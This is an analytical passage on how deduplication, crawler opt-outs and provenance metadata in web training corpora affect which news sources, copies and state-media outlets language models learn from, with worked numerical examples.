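The second objection is right about the pages but may matter little in practice. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open 70-billion-parameter model, uses the same weights and describes them as heuristic choices informed by small experiments. It found that clusters of 1,000 pages or more usually contain disclaimers, terms and conditions and similar templates, and the AI company Zyphra found mostly repeated advertisements and licence texts in large clusters. But web pages from clusters of more than 1,000 made up less than 0.01% of K2-V2's final training mix. Those from clusters of 2 to 100 made up 37% of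 the mix, which was nearly two thirds of its ordinary English web text. Most copied news stories would fall in clusters of 2 to 100, so the weights of 3 and 5 matter far more than the weight of 10.

### What a copy count measures

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM360 K2*, list three reasons a page can have many copies: many sites use the same template, people repost a well-regarded article, or the crawler visits one page many times. They conclude that only some copying is an indirect sign of quality. K2-V2 argues for using repeated visits, calling the number of years a page stays online a simple but effective signal.

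A page that the crawler visited 28 times and a story that it found once on each of 28 hosts both produce a cluster of 28, so the count alone cannot distinguish them. The count also depends on the crawler's schedule. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026) built a European Portuguese corpus from the web archive Arquivo.pt, which visits some news sites daily and the general web quarterly. Deduplicating each collection separately removed about 80% of the documents, which they attribute partly to the daily visits to news pages. A newspaper article can therefore have a higher count than a blog post simply because the archive visits newspapers more often. The corpus limits the weights of very large clusters, but that would not correct for the schedule.

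Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *xGen-small Technical Report*, count separately how many snapshots contain a text and how many domains carry it. They use these counts alongside other signs of quality to choose what to repeat. They object to leaving some duplicates in a corpus so that popular texts automatically appear more often, because this hides a sampling decision inside the cleaning process. They found in their own tests that texts with more copies were often better, but they note that the published evidence for this is limited.

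Even two separate counts would not show whether a text is accurate or whether the hosts reported it independently. A news agency's story would have a high domain count because many newspapers subscribe to the agency. The attack on a virologist that the PAPERWALL network placed on all its active sites would also have a high count, because one operator ran the sites.

In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) count how many datasets contain a text, instead of how many pages do. Several research groups have built web datasets for the same languages, and they treat each group's decision to keep a text as evidence of its quality. For Arabic, they kept only the texts that appeared in at least two datasets, which left 54.1 billion of 300.9 billion tokens. A model trained on these texts scored 0.161 on benchmarks, compared with 0.154 for one trained on ArabicWeb24, the best single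 dataset.

The votes are less independent than the method assumes. One of the datasets, CulturaX, partly consists of text from another, the multilingual version of C4, so a text that appears in both may have only one independent vote. Copying also makes it easier to collect votes. If two datasets each independently keep any page with a probability of 10%, a page without copies has a 1% chance of being in both, while a story on 28 pages has about a 90% chance of having at least one copy in each. The method may still find well-written text, as the benchmark scores suggest, but it gives widely republished text a large advantage.

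ArabicWeb24 is also a counterexample to the idea that text without copies is poor. It was the best single dataset, even though 93.8% of its documents remained after Alrashed and Orabona removed duplicates between the datasets. That share may partly reflect the order of processing, because the method keeps whichever copy it reaches first. Alrashed and Orabona conclude that agreement between datasets is a sign of quality, but that its absence is not a sign of poor quality.

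### Rules that keep some of the copies

Some builders reduce repetition without cutting every cluster to one page. *SoftDedup*, by He, Xiong and colleagues, keeps every page but samples text less often for training if it is very common in the corpus. Every host's version then has some chance of being used in training.

Wang and colleagues decide how many copies of each repeated passage to keep. They reuse their formula for the number of copies that survive in a corpus split into shards, but here the number of shards only sets how strictly to delete. With a setting of 20, the formula would keep on average 1.9 of 2 copies, 7.5 of 20, 5.4 of 40 and almost none of 200. Their final rule also keeps fewer copies of long passages, which are more likely to be templates or direct copies. The paragraphs of a news agency's story are long and directly copied, so the rule would keep fewer copies of them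 than of short phrases that many writers use.

Nijkamp and colleagues observe that partial deduplication and repetition recipes tend to have similar results. With both, a text with 28 copies gets more weight than a text with one, but much less than 28 times as much. This seems sensible for news. A story that many editors chose to print may well be more important than one that nobody reprinted, but each reprint doesn't separately confirm the story.

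### Which page survives

FineWeb's builders chose at random which copy to keep, and Vinagre and colleagues report that random choice is also the default in Datatrove, the open-source software that came out of the FineWeb project. Many builders who use Datatrove have probably never deliberately decided which host's page to keep.

K2-V2 has an explicit rule for choosing between copies, which is to keep a document from a curated collection over one from Common Crawl, and otherwise to keep the newer document. The curated collections include Wikipedia, court opinions, patents and academic papers. If a scraper site has copied a Wikipedia article, the rule keeps Wikipedia's own version, provided that the software recognises the two as copies. The rule works well here because each collection comes from a known source. But none of the collections is a news archive, so when a news story has been copied,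 the rule normally keeps the newest version.

Keeping the newest page is clearly better within one site but can select the wrong page between sites. If an agency corrects a story on its own page, the latest capture of that page has the correction. Between sites, the newest page may be a copy that a scraper site made months later, or just the page that the crawler visited last. The rule also discards the original if the agency has taken it offline and a copy remains. A builder could avoid this by first keeping the latest capture of each address and then using a different rule to choose between hosts. Choosing the earliest publication date would be reasonable, though these dates can be missing or wrong.

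Alrashed and Orabona keep the first copy that their software processes. This makes the result reproducible, but the order in which a builder loads the datasets then determines which version survives. Wang and colleagues similarly keep the copies of repeated passages that appear in the documents with the lowest identification numbers. If those numbers follow the crawl order or the alphabetical order of the addresses, the same hosts' copies will be kept repeatedly. Choosing at random would at least spread the removals across hosts.

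Nijkamp and colleagues keep several variants from each cluster, mainly so that they can repeat a good text in different wordings during training. Vinagre and colleagues' version of Datatrove can keep every copy and label it with its cluster. This takes more storage, but it lets a builder decide later which copies to use and try several rules without repeating the deduplication.

### The agency's story after deduplication

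If the builder keeps one random page from the invented example's cluster of 28 full-length pages, the chances are:

| Host of the surviving page | Pages in the cluster | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | 1 | 1 in 28 (3.6%) |
| A local newspaper | 12 | 12 in 28 (42.9%) |
| A portal | 5 | 5 in 28 (17.9%) |
| A scraper site | 6 | 6 in 28 (21.4%) |
| A partisan site | 4 | 4 in 28 (14.3%) |

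In 10 of 28 cases, the page that is kept comes from a scraper or partisan site. Six of these are scraper pages that copy the agency's text exactly, so keeping them changes only which host the text is linked to. The four partisan pages also change the text the model is trained on.

Random choice does not make altered versions more common on average, since they were already 4 of the 28 pages. But for each story, a minority version either becomes the only copy kept from its cluster or disappears. If a partisan page is kept, the agency sentence it replaced stays in the corpus only if it was in the first half of the story, because the half-length version kept from the other cluster still contains it.

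TxT360's weights would then repeat the surviving page five times. In one story out of seven, the model would train on the partisan sentence five times, possibly with nothing to contradict it. The weight depends on the cluster's size, even though 24 of its 28 pages had the other sentence. A builder could prevent this by comparing the pages in each cluster before deleting any, and keeping one with the most common wording. This would remove isolated changes, but it would also favour an old error over a correction that only the agency had made.

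Keeping three random pages instead of one would reduce the risk of losing the agency's version. The chance that every kept page is partisan would fall from 14.3% to about 0.1%, but the chance of keeping at least one altered version would rise to 38%. Three variants are better for a model that can weigh conflicting accounts, though a builder who wants no altered versions has to identify them.

FineWeb2 deduplicates pages before filtering them, which can lose a story entirely. If the copy it randomly keeps is a scraper page full of advertising text, the filters may reject that page, and the full-length story disappears even though 27 other pages carried it. Filtering first would avoid this, because it would remove failing pages before a copy is chosen.

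### When deduplication separates sources again

Copying narrows the accuracy gap between a strong site and a weak one, and deduplication can restore it, depending on how many copied pages remain on the weak site. In the earlier example, the strong site was right 95% of the time, the weak site's own articles were right 60% of the time, and 70% of the weak site's pages were copies.

Let *c* again be that share of copies, and *q* the fraction of them that survive deduplication. If all its own articles survive, deduplication leaves 1 − *c* + *cq* of its pages, of which 1 − *c* are its own. The original gap of 35 points therefore becomes

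35 × (1 − *c*) / (1 − *c* + *cq*).

| What happens to the weak site's copies | *q* | Its apparent accuracy | Gap to the strong site |
|---|---|---|---|
| All survive | 1 | 84.5% | 10.5 points |
| Each story is on 2 hosts, random choice | 0.5 | 78.8% | 16.2 points |
| Each story is on 10 hosts, random choice | 0.1 | 66.6% | 28.4 points |
| The original always survives | 0 | 60.0% | 35.0 points |

Even keeping a random copy of each story helps, especially when stories are widely copied, because any one copying site then keeps only a few of them. But most clusters in Metales and colleagues' news sample spanned just two outlets, and for those clusters random choice recovers less than a quarter of the lost gap. If the weak site always publishes its copies later, a rule that always keeps the newest page could recover nothing, and it would also remove those stories from the strong site.

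Repetition can reverse the gain from deduplication. Suppose that each copied story is on two hosts and that each page has only one capture. The weak site starts with 30 of its own articles and 70 copies, and randomly choosing which host's version to keep leaves 35 of those copies. Under TxT360's weights, each surviving copy then appears three times in training and each of the site's own articles once, for totals of 105 and 30. The weak site's apparent accuracy rises to 87.2%, and the gap between the two sites shrinks to 7.8 points, less than before deduplication. If the builder had kept the originals instead, repetition would have added weight only to the strong site's pages.

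All these figures are calculated from invented values. They also assume that the model has information about which host each page came from, but without source labels, that information can come only from clues in the text. If exact copies contain no such clues, the builder's choice of which host's page to keep makes no difference to the model. The choice still matters when a newspaper's copy credits the agency and a scraper's copy doesn't. It also matters to anyone who later uses the remaining web addresses to audit the corpus or add labels.

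### Choosing by reliability, and testing the result

None of these pipelines uses the reliability of the host sites to choose which copy to keep. K2-V2 comes closest because it prefers curated collections, but it ranks whole collections and treats all of Common Crawl alike. Companies that do not publish their methods may do more.

A builder could keep the copy on the host with the best rating. In the example, this would avoid the scraper and partisan pages if raters had assessed them and at least one of the newspapers. It would often keep a newspaper's copy instead of the agency's page. This would still credit the wrong source, but a reasonably careful one. The main difficulty is that raters have not assessed many of the smaller sites that republish news. A rule that treated unrated sites as unreliable would penalise small local papers along with scrapers.

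Builders would not see the benefit of such a rule in the tests they now use. Penedo and colleagues compared versions of FineWeb on eight benchmarks, including school science questions, everyday reasoning and general knowledge. A model trained on the partisan version of a news story would probably get the same score as one trained on the agency's. For FineWeb2, they used 84 tests in nine languages and acknowledge that these do not measure bias or diversity. Nijkamp and colleagues say that builders compete on benchmark scores when they release a corpus, which rewards leaving in extra copies of popular text.

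None of these projects tested whether its choice of copies changed which sources a model treats as reliable. Researchers could test this by training a small model on each of two versions of a corpus, both with source labels on the documents. One version would keep the original from each cluster and the other would keep a random copy, but they would otherwise be identical. Researchers could then compare how likely each model is to treat new claims from the copied and the copying sites as true. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models, so two more would be a modest addition for a group with similar resources. Finding enough clusters in which the original is known would be harder.

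## When the original is blocked and the copies are not

A builder can keep the original version of a news story only if the crawl contains it. Many careful publishers now ask AI crawlers to stay away, while other sites that carry the same stories still allow them.

### What an opt-out covers

Under a convention that dates from 1994, a site's owner can place a file called robots.txt at the root of the domain. Each rule in the file names a crawler and the parts of the site it should not visit. Common Crawl's crawler is CCBot and OpenAI's is GPTBot, so a newspaper can refuse one or both. Compliance is voluntary. If a site has no such file, the convention allows crawlers to visit everything.

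These rules cover only addresses on one host, so a news agency's opt-out does not apply to copies of its stories on other sites. Southern (2026) reports in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* that Reuters now blocks AI bots by default and admits only approved ones. Reuters also supplies stories to other publishers, whose sites have their own rules.

Newer signals have the same limitation. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support a proposed marker for refusing AI training. That marker would also go in the robots.txt file. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's standards body, IPTC, lists other techniques, including tags in the code of individual pages. Such a tag is attached to the article rather than the whole site, but a site that copies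 only the text omits it.

Common Crawl follows each site's robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the crawl, so older snapshots still hold pages from sites that have since opted out. Unless a builder applies today's files to old snapshots, opt-outs mainly affect recent news. The crawler also misses any correction that appears only on the agency's own blocked site.

### Reliable sites opt out more often

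Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. In May 2025, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file completely refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. For a corpus built from Common Crawl, the share that refused CCBot matters more:

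| Sites that refuse CCBot | September 2023 | January 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable news | 4.8% | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Misinformation | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |

By May 2025, 51.7% of the reputable sites and 96.9% of the misinformation sites still allowed CCBot. If every site had supplied the same number of pages, the ratio of reputable to misinformation pages in a new snapshot would have fallen by 47%. This is only a rough guide because sites differ enormously in size.

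The gap in actual access may be smaller. Some sites refuse to send pages to a crawler regardless of their robots.txt file. When the researchers requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites appeared to block the requests. The researchers didn't run this test for CCBot or look at any training data.

Large publishers now commonly block AI training crawlers. BuzzStream found that 79 of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one, according to Search Engine Journal. *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026) describes a more recent case. No later count seems to repeat the comparison with misinformation sites. Allowing crawlers does not in itself mean a site is unreliable. Press Gazette names seven of the 50 biggest sites that let in all 11 AI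 crawlers checked, including The Independent, Politico and the Drudge Report. The study by Horne and colleagues found that the Drudge Report had repeatedly copied The New York Times.

Some publishers may eventually unblock AI crawlers. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025) found that blocking them reduced large publishers' traffic, including visits from human readers.

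In the invented example of an agency story on 40 pages, opt-outs change which copy a builder is likely to keep. Suppose the agency opts out first, then half of the newspapers in each group, then all the newspapers, while the portals, scraper sites and partisan sites stay open. The builder still keeps one random page from the cluster of full-length versions.

| Who opts out | Pages left | Full-length pages left | Kept page is partisan | Kept page is scraped or partisan |
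|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 28 | 14% | 36% |
| The agency | 39 | 27 | 15% | 37% |
| The agency and half the newspapers | 27 | 21 | 19% | 48% |
| The agency and all the newspapers | 15 | 15 | 27% | 67% |

The agency's opt-out makes almost no difference. The newspapers' opt-outs matter much more, and in the last row they also remove the half-length versions. If a partisan page then survives deduplication, the corpus doesn't contain the sentence that page replaced.

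### State media in English web crawls

The best evidence that opt-outs have changed a real corpus comes from WorldStateMedia, a dataset described in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. Researchers built it by extracting 118 million articles from FineWeb and FineWeb2 whose web addresses matched a list of state-media outlets. They classified the outlets as editorially controlled, such as RT, or independent, such as the BBC.

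Among the English state-media pages, the controlled outlets' share rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Opt-outs do not explain all of this rise, because in an earlier jump in 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. In the later jump, independent pages fell several-fold while controlled pages changed far less, and the researchers attribute this to independent outlets opting out.

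They date this later jump from late 2024, but in their figures for individual snapshots, the share had already risen from about 70% at the end of 2023 to 81% in early 2024. Reputable sites were rapidly adopting CCBot rules in those months, which supports the explanation. The explanation is still inferred from page counts, since the researchers don't report checking the outlets' robots.txt files. Old copies of those files in the Internet Archive could settle the question for each outlet.

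The results also depend on which year's ratings are used. The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, and in 2025 the raters moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. Its pages therefore count as controlled even in 2013. Under the 2022 ratings, the controlled share of pages still rises, from 33% to 82%, but independent outlets end with 18% of the pages instead of 7%. A controlled outlet also isn't necessarily inaccurate. The category includes Al Jazeera, and the researchers don't judge any outlet's truthfulness.

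A share of 93% could suggest that the corpus is filling up with controlled media, but state media of all kinds made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares gives:

| Share of all English pages | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled state media | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent state media | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets gained little, and independent ones almost disappeared. But these figures leave out copies on other hosts, which may be numerous, judging by Waight and colleagues' search. Nobody has measured whether the independent outlets' text disappeared along with their pages.

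### Training without the opted-out sites

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested what a model loses if its developer respects opt-outs. They started from FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb. For a second version, they removed every site whose robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler on a list in January 2025, even from older snapshots. This cut the tokens by 8%. For a third version, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, which cut about 4% more. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from each version.

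| Training data | Average on ten general tests | Questions on New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

The averages hardly differ, and the second model's small lead comes from a single test on which it scored 57.5% against 52.2%. Fan and colleagues interpret the last column as a loss of specific knowledge from the newspaper. The evidence is weak because a drop of 1.4 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance, and guessing among four options would score 25%. Larger models learn more from each article and might show a clearer loss.

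The team found a more noticeable loss on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead a model. They suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist falsified facts. In another experiment, they added opted-out sites back near the end of a longer training run. Medical sites raised the score on a test of biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, while news sites made little difference to the score on questions based on Reuters articles (65.1% without them, 64.6% with them). But the medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the news sites only about one billion, so subject matter may not explain the different results.

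Fan and colleagues looked for copies on other hosts but did not remove them. They counted documents that shared a 50-gram, a run of 50 consecutive words or word pieces, with text from three opted-out sites.

| Site | Matching documents, full corpus | Matching documents, opted-out sites removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% | 25% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% | 9% |
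| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% | 35% |

Three quarters of the matches with The New York Times remained after filtering removed the newspaper's own site. The team read some of them and found that many were republished articles, including on personal blogs. The filtering also reduced the corpus's share of news articles and increased its share of personal blogs. A model trained on the filtered corpus would still be trained on some of the newspaper's reporting, but from sites with no editors.

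Fan and colleagues think republication helps explain why removing the news publishers did so little harm. That is plausible, but other journalists report the same facts in their own words, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A fourth version of the corpus, without the opted-out sites or any copies of their text, could. If a model trained on it did clearly worse than the others on questions about the news, that would show the copies had limited the harm.

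### OpenAI and The New York Times

The same question came up when The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. The complaint included examples of ChatGPT reproducing passages of Times articles almost word for word. OpenAI (2024) replied publicly on 8 January that these seemed to come from articles that were years old and had "proliferated on multiple third-party websites". It added that memorisation is more common when pieces of a text appear on many sites, and accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts. It also noted that The Times had opted out of OpenAI's crawler in August 2023.

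The newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, responded that the post "concedes that OpenAI used The Times's work" to build ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024). In March, The New York Times' *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024) stated that the prompts contained only the first few words or sentences of articles, and that the newspaper had to test the model this way because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. The memorandum did not directly address the copies on other sites.

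One argument in the memorandum does depend on third-party copies. The model's outputs lacked the newspaper's copyright notices. The newspaper argued that OpenAI must have removed them, because Common Crawl saves pages exactly as published. But a third-party copy may never have carried the notice. Ordinary text extraction could also remove one from the foot of a Times page, so the missing notices don't show which page the model learned from.

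OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since models rarely memorise long texts that appear only once in their training data, and Fan and colleagues found such copies in a public corpus. But OpenAI linked to just a few examples and did not say how many copies its training data contained. The data could also have included the newspaper's own pages. If the explanation is right, the August 2023 opt-out was largely ineffective for these articles, because a later crawl could collect them again from the other sites.

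In March 2025 a judge allowed the main copyright claims to proceed and dismissed some others, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the ruling did not establish where the model had found the articles.

### Removing addresses or removing text

Removing pages by address takes little work, because a builder only has to look up each host in a list. Fan and colleagues call it the most practical approach available. But it deletes everything on the host, including agency stories and press releases by writers who may not have opted out, and it leaves copies of the publisher's own text on other sites.

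Removal by text match would catch many of those copies. Fan and colleagues would have lost only another 0.27% of documents by deleting every remaining match with The New York Times. But some deletions would be mistakes. Their matches with Stack Exchange included a stanza of Poe's "The Raven" that a user had quoted. One match with Medical Xpress was an AP report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, which the newspaper Hamodia had also printed. Deleting Hamodia's copy because Medical Xpress had opted out would make no sense, since neither wrote the report.

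A text search also needs the publisher's articles for comparison, but a builder who respects the opt-out can't crawl them. Older snapshots may contain some of them, but not recent ones. The publisher could instead supply hashes of its passages, which would let a builder find exact matches without receiving readable articles.

In the 40-page example, filtering out the agency's address removes one page and leaves 39. Searching for any shared run of 50 words finds all 40, including the 24 on newspaper sites that presumably paid for the story. If the builder deletes them all, the corpus loses the story unless somebody else reported it. As a compromise, the builder could search by text but keep pages from licensed clients, using a list from the agency. If the portals also have licences, this would leave 29 pages, all with the agency's wording, and remove the ten scraped and partisan ones. The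 agency would have to accept that its clients' copies stay in the corpus, and some agencies may have opted out to prevent that.

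## Recording who wrote a text as well as who hosts it

A corpus builder who wants to keep a news agency's story on its clients' pages but remove it from scraper sites needs to know who wrote each text as well as who hosts it. Corpora usually store the page's address, which identifies only the host. The builder has to infer the original source from other evidence on the page or by comparing the page with others, and should record that source in a separate field, along with the evidence.

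### Chinese state media on American local news sites

In *Faithfully Implementing Propaganda*, Szadziewski, Irwin and Carrdus (2024) of the Uyghur Human Rights Project, an advocacy group, describe an article about Xi Jinping's policies in Xinjiang on the website of KLAS-TV, a Las Vegas television station. The text came from the Global Times, a tabloid that the Chinese Communist Party controls. Stations in Washington, Sacramento and several other cities also hosted Global Times articles. All these stations belong to Nexstar, the largest owner of US television stations, which gets the articles through an agreement with PR Newswire.

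Szadziewski and colleagues criticise Nexstar for publishing such material without mentioning its source. At least some later pages did carry a notice. A personal newsletter by soyonbo, *Xi Jinping on Your Local News Website*, quotes one from the foot of a Global Times article that KRON, a Nexstar station in San Francisco, published in December 2025. The notice describes the content as "not written by or endorsed by" KRON, its advertisers or Nexstar. It doesn't name the actual author, although the headline begins with "Global Times:". Soyonbo also claims that Common Crawl collects these pages, but doesn't identify a snapshot that contains one.

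The Mammoth Times, an American local newspaper, hosts a similar article, Global Times' *Xi urges concerted efforts to better build beautiful Xinjiang* (2025). A record for this page could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Mammoth Times | Page address |
| Distributor | Prodigy | Byline and dateline |
| Originating source | Global Times | Headline, link to the original, contact details |
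| Other source of content | Xinhua, China's state news agency | Eight credits in the text |
| Stated date | 25 September 2025 | Dateline |

Software that took the author's name from the byline would record Prodigy, a press-release service. Searching for the word "source" would not help much, because it appears beside three different organisations at the foot of the page. The Global Times also probably wrote the article before the date on the release, since the article describes a ceremony on the morning of Thursday 25 September as still to come.

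Some texts need another field, for the organisation behind the author. CGTN America's *Commemoration of 55th Anniversary of Ping-Pong Diplomacy Held in Beijing* (2026) is a press release from an American government register of foreign agents' material. The source line at the end names CGTN America, but according to a notice in the opening line, the company MediaLinks TV distributed the release on behalf of CCTV, the Chinese state television network.

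### How reliable each clue is

Most of the evidence on a page is under the host's control, and the host can leave it out or change it.

| Evidence | What it can indicate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Byline | Writer or agency | Hosts change it, and software often extracts it wrongly |
| Dateline | Place of reporting, often the agency | Some copies keep the place and drop the agency |
| Agency credit in the text | The agency | May apply to only one fact in the article |
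| Copyright line | Owner of the text | Often belongs to the site's template |
| Canonical link | Address of the original | May point to the copy |
| Structured page data | Author, publisher and dates | The host fills it in |
| Publication date | Which version came first | May be the date of republication |
| First crawl date | Latest date by which the text existed | Depends on the crawler's schedule |
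| Signed content credential | Who signed the file, and whether it has changed | Rare for text |

A *canonical link* is a tag in a page's code that gives search engines the preferred address for an article. A newspaper can point this link to the agency's page, which directly identifies the original, but it can also point the link to its own page. *Structured page data* lists facts such as the author and date in a machine-readable form. A dataset builder has to collect both before extracting the text.

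A *signed content credential* is a cryptographic record attached to a file. Anyone can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since, so a credential is the strongest evidence in the table when one exists. But the signer may not be the author, and a valid signature does not show that the text is accurate. Publishers have mostly used credentials for photographs and video, and a site that copies only the words of an article will usually not copy the credential.

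Dates need care because old stories can resurface. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) mentions the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines as an example of a false report that spread across many sources. The report began in 2008, when an article about the airline's real bankruptcy in 2002 reappeared without its date. A crawler that first found the article in 2008 would have recorded a first crawl date six years after the article was published. That date would still have been correct as the latest point by which the text existed.

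*Author Unknown* (Hatwar, Partridge and colleagues, 2024) found that common tools often fail to extract bylines correctly. Volunteers recorded who wrote 754 news articles in ten languages, naming an organisation such as Reuters where the page gave one as the author. The researchers compared these names with the output of five existing tools and a simple one of their own. On a measure of character overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, the best tool scored 0.66 in Spanish, 0.48 in English and 0.15 in Hindi. No tool was best in every language.

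The test was small, with at most 100 articles per language and one annotator for each, and the tools have changed since. But it suggests that many of the bylines Lazzaroni and colleagues extracted from CC-News could be wrong. Hatwar and colleagues also note that sites' use of author tags changes with social media and search engine guidance. A rule that works on pages from one year may therefore fail on pages from another.

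Rules written for one publisher at a time extract metadata more accurately than general tools. *PACE* uses a language model to write such rules from a few sample pages, then applies them to new pages without the model. In a test on about 96 pages from 21 publishers and other sites, it extracted 75.5% of metadata correctly, compared with 57.4% for Trafilatura, a widely used general tool. *PACE* reports only an overall score for the 11 fields tested, which include author, dates and canonical link. GPT-5.4 both wrote PACE's rules and supplied the reference answers, which may have favoured PACE.

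### Which credits survive text extraction

Credits inside the article are more likely to reach the model than those around it. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared three ways of extracting text from about 900,000 Common Crawl pages. Common Crawl's ready-made text files contained many copyright statements and standard notices. Trafilatura and another tool, Resiliparse, removed most of these, though Resiliparse kept about 10% more text than Trafilatura, including some dates.

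*WCXB* (2026) measured how often extractors keep passages from outside a page's main content. Resiliparse kept 22.8% of them and Trafilatura 6.6%. According to *AICC* (2025), FineWeb and RefinedWeb used Trafilatura, while DCLM and Dolma used Resiliparse. A disclaimer at the foot of a page, like KRON's, would therefore be more likely to survive in DCLM than in FineWeb. The notice about CCTV should survive in both because it is in the first paragraph.

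These are inferences from general tests of page clutter, since none of the three counted credits or disclaimers. For a simple direct test, a builder could collect several hundred pages with known agency credits, run each extractor on them, and count how many credits remain at the top, middle and foot.

### Working out who copied whom

When a page has no credit, its mistakes can reveal that it shares an origin with another page. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) starts from the observation that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Two careful sources will often agree because both are right. If two sources give the same unusual wrong answer, one probably copied the other or both copied a third.

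Their method compares the facts that two sources state and counts the shared right answers (*k*ₜ), the shared wrong answers (*k*𝒻) and the differences (*k*𝒹). Written as odds, their formula is

odds of copying = prior odds × [(1 − ε + *c*ε) / (1 − ε)]^*k*ₜ × [(*cn* + ε − *c*ε) / ε]^*k*𝒻 × (1 − *c*)^*k*𝒹.

Suppose an independent source has a 20% chance of getting a fact wrong (ε), a copier has an 80% chance of taking any given fact from the other source (*c*), and each fact has 100 possible wrong answers (*n*). Each shared right answer then multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 400. Each difference divides them by five.

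For example, suppose there is a 10% chance beforehand that one of two sites copies the other, and that they agree on ten claims. If all ten are right, the chance of copying rises to 41%. If nine are right and one is wrong, it rises to 99.6%.

The method works best on details that can be wrong in many ways, such as a casualty figure or the spelling of a name. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so with these values a shared error would multiply the odds by about four instead of 400. Dong and colleagues therefore assume more than one wrong answer. Their basic formula also assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely, so two reporters who relied on the same outdated official figure would look like copiers. The paper offers an extension for such cases.

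A builder seldom needs this formula for word-for-word copies, because the shared wording is already very strong evidence of copying. It could be more useful for the rewritten versions that MinHash misses, if software can first extract comparable facts from the articles. The 2009 method was designed for databases with fixed fields, so applying it to news would take a lot of extra work.

The formula does not show which source copied the other, so Dong and colleagues infer this by comparing the accuracy of the shared facts with each source's overall accuracy. In the earlier example, the strong site was right 95% of the time and the weak site's own articles were right 60% of the time. If the articles that appear on both sites are right 95% of the time, the weak site probably copied them, because their accuracy matches the rest of the strong site's work.

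This inference needs a lot of data. In an example from the paper, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources copy from a third. A simple majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The full method gets all five right by repeatedly updating its estimates of the facts, the copying and each source's accuracy. But even in the final round, no direction of copying has a probability above 55%.

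For a single news story, there is usually better evidence of which page copied which, such as an earlier publication date, a credit or a link to the original. Leftovers in the page's code can also indicate the source, like the picture that a PAPERWALL site loaded from Le Parisien's server. If the direction of copying remains unclear, the builder can record that the two pages share an origin and mark the original source as unknown.

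### Counting a copied report once

If we know which pages share an origin, we can correct the count of independent reports without knowing which page came first. Suppose five pages carry the same report that a minister has resigned, and two reporters working independently write that the minister has not. Before anyone reads these pages, the claim is as likely to be true as false. Each source is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no claims.

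A source that is right 80% of the time is four times as likely to report a resignation when it happened as when it didn't. Each independent report from such a source therefore multiplies the odds that its version is true by four.

| How the five pages count | Calculation | Odds on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| As five reports | 4⁵ / 4² | 64 to 1 for |
| As one report | 4¹ / 4² | 4 to 1 against |

Counting pages gives the claim a probability of 98.5%, while counting reports gives it 20%.

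Copiers sometimes check a story, and those that do shouldn't be ignored completely. Dong and colleagues give a copier a fraction of a vote, equal to the chance that it obtained the fact independently. If the first page is the original and each of the other four had a 20% chance of checking the claim, the five pages have 1.8 votes in total. The odds are then about 1.3 to 1 against the claim. An exact calculation gives 2.3 to 1 against, so the fractional votes give copiers somewhat too much weight.

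These calculations should use the accuracy of the originating source. If the five pages all carried a report from an agency that is right 95% of the time, that one report would multiply the odds by 19, slightly outweighing the two opposing reports, which together shift the odds by a factor of 16 in the other direction. A builder who used the accuracy of the hosts instead could get a very different answer.

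### Website ratings applied to copied text

Researchers who train software to detect misinformation often label each article with the rating of its website. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, did this with news from 2017 to 2022. They began with a collection of 7.2 million articles, matched each to a publisher by its web address, and took the publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check. They dropped news aggregators and social media sites, partly to remove republished articles. The original collection had misattributed many of the remaining 488 publishers.

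About 1.5 million of the 6.7 million relabelled articles, or 22%, were duplicates, which the researchers removed. Some were probably repeated captures from one publisher. The researchers do not report how many duplicates had copies on both reliable and unreliable sites, so the 22% figure does not show how many had contradictory labels.

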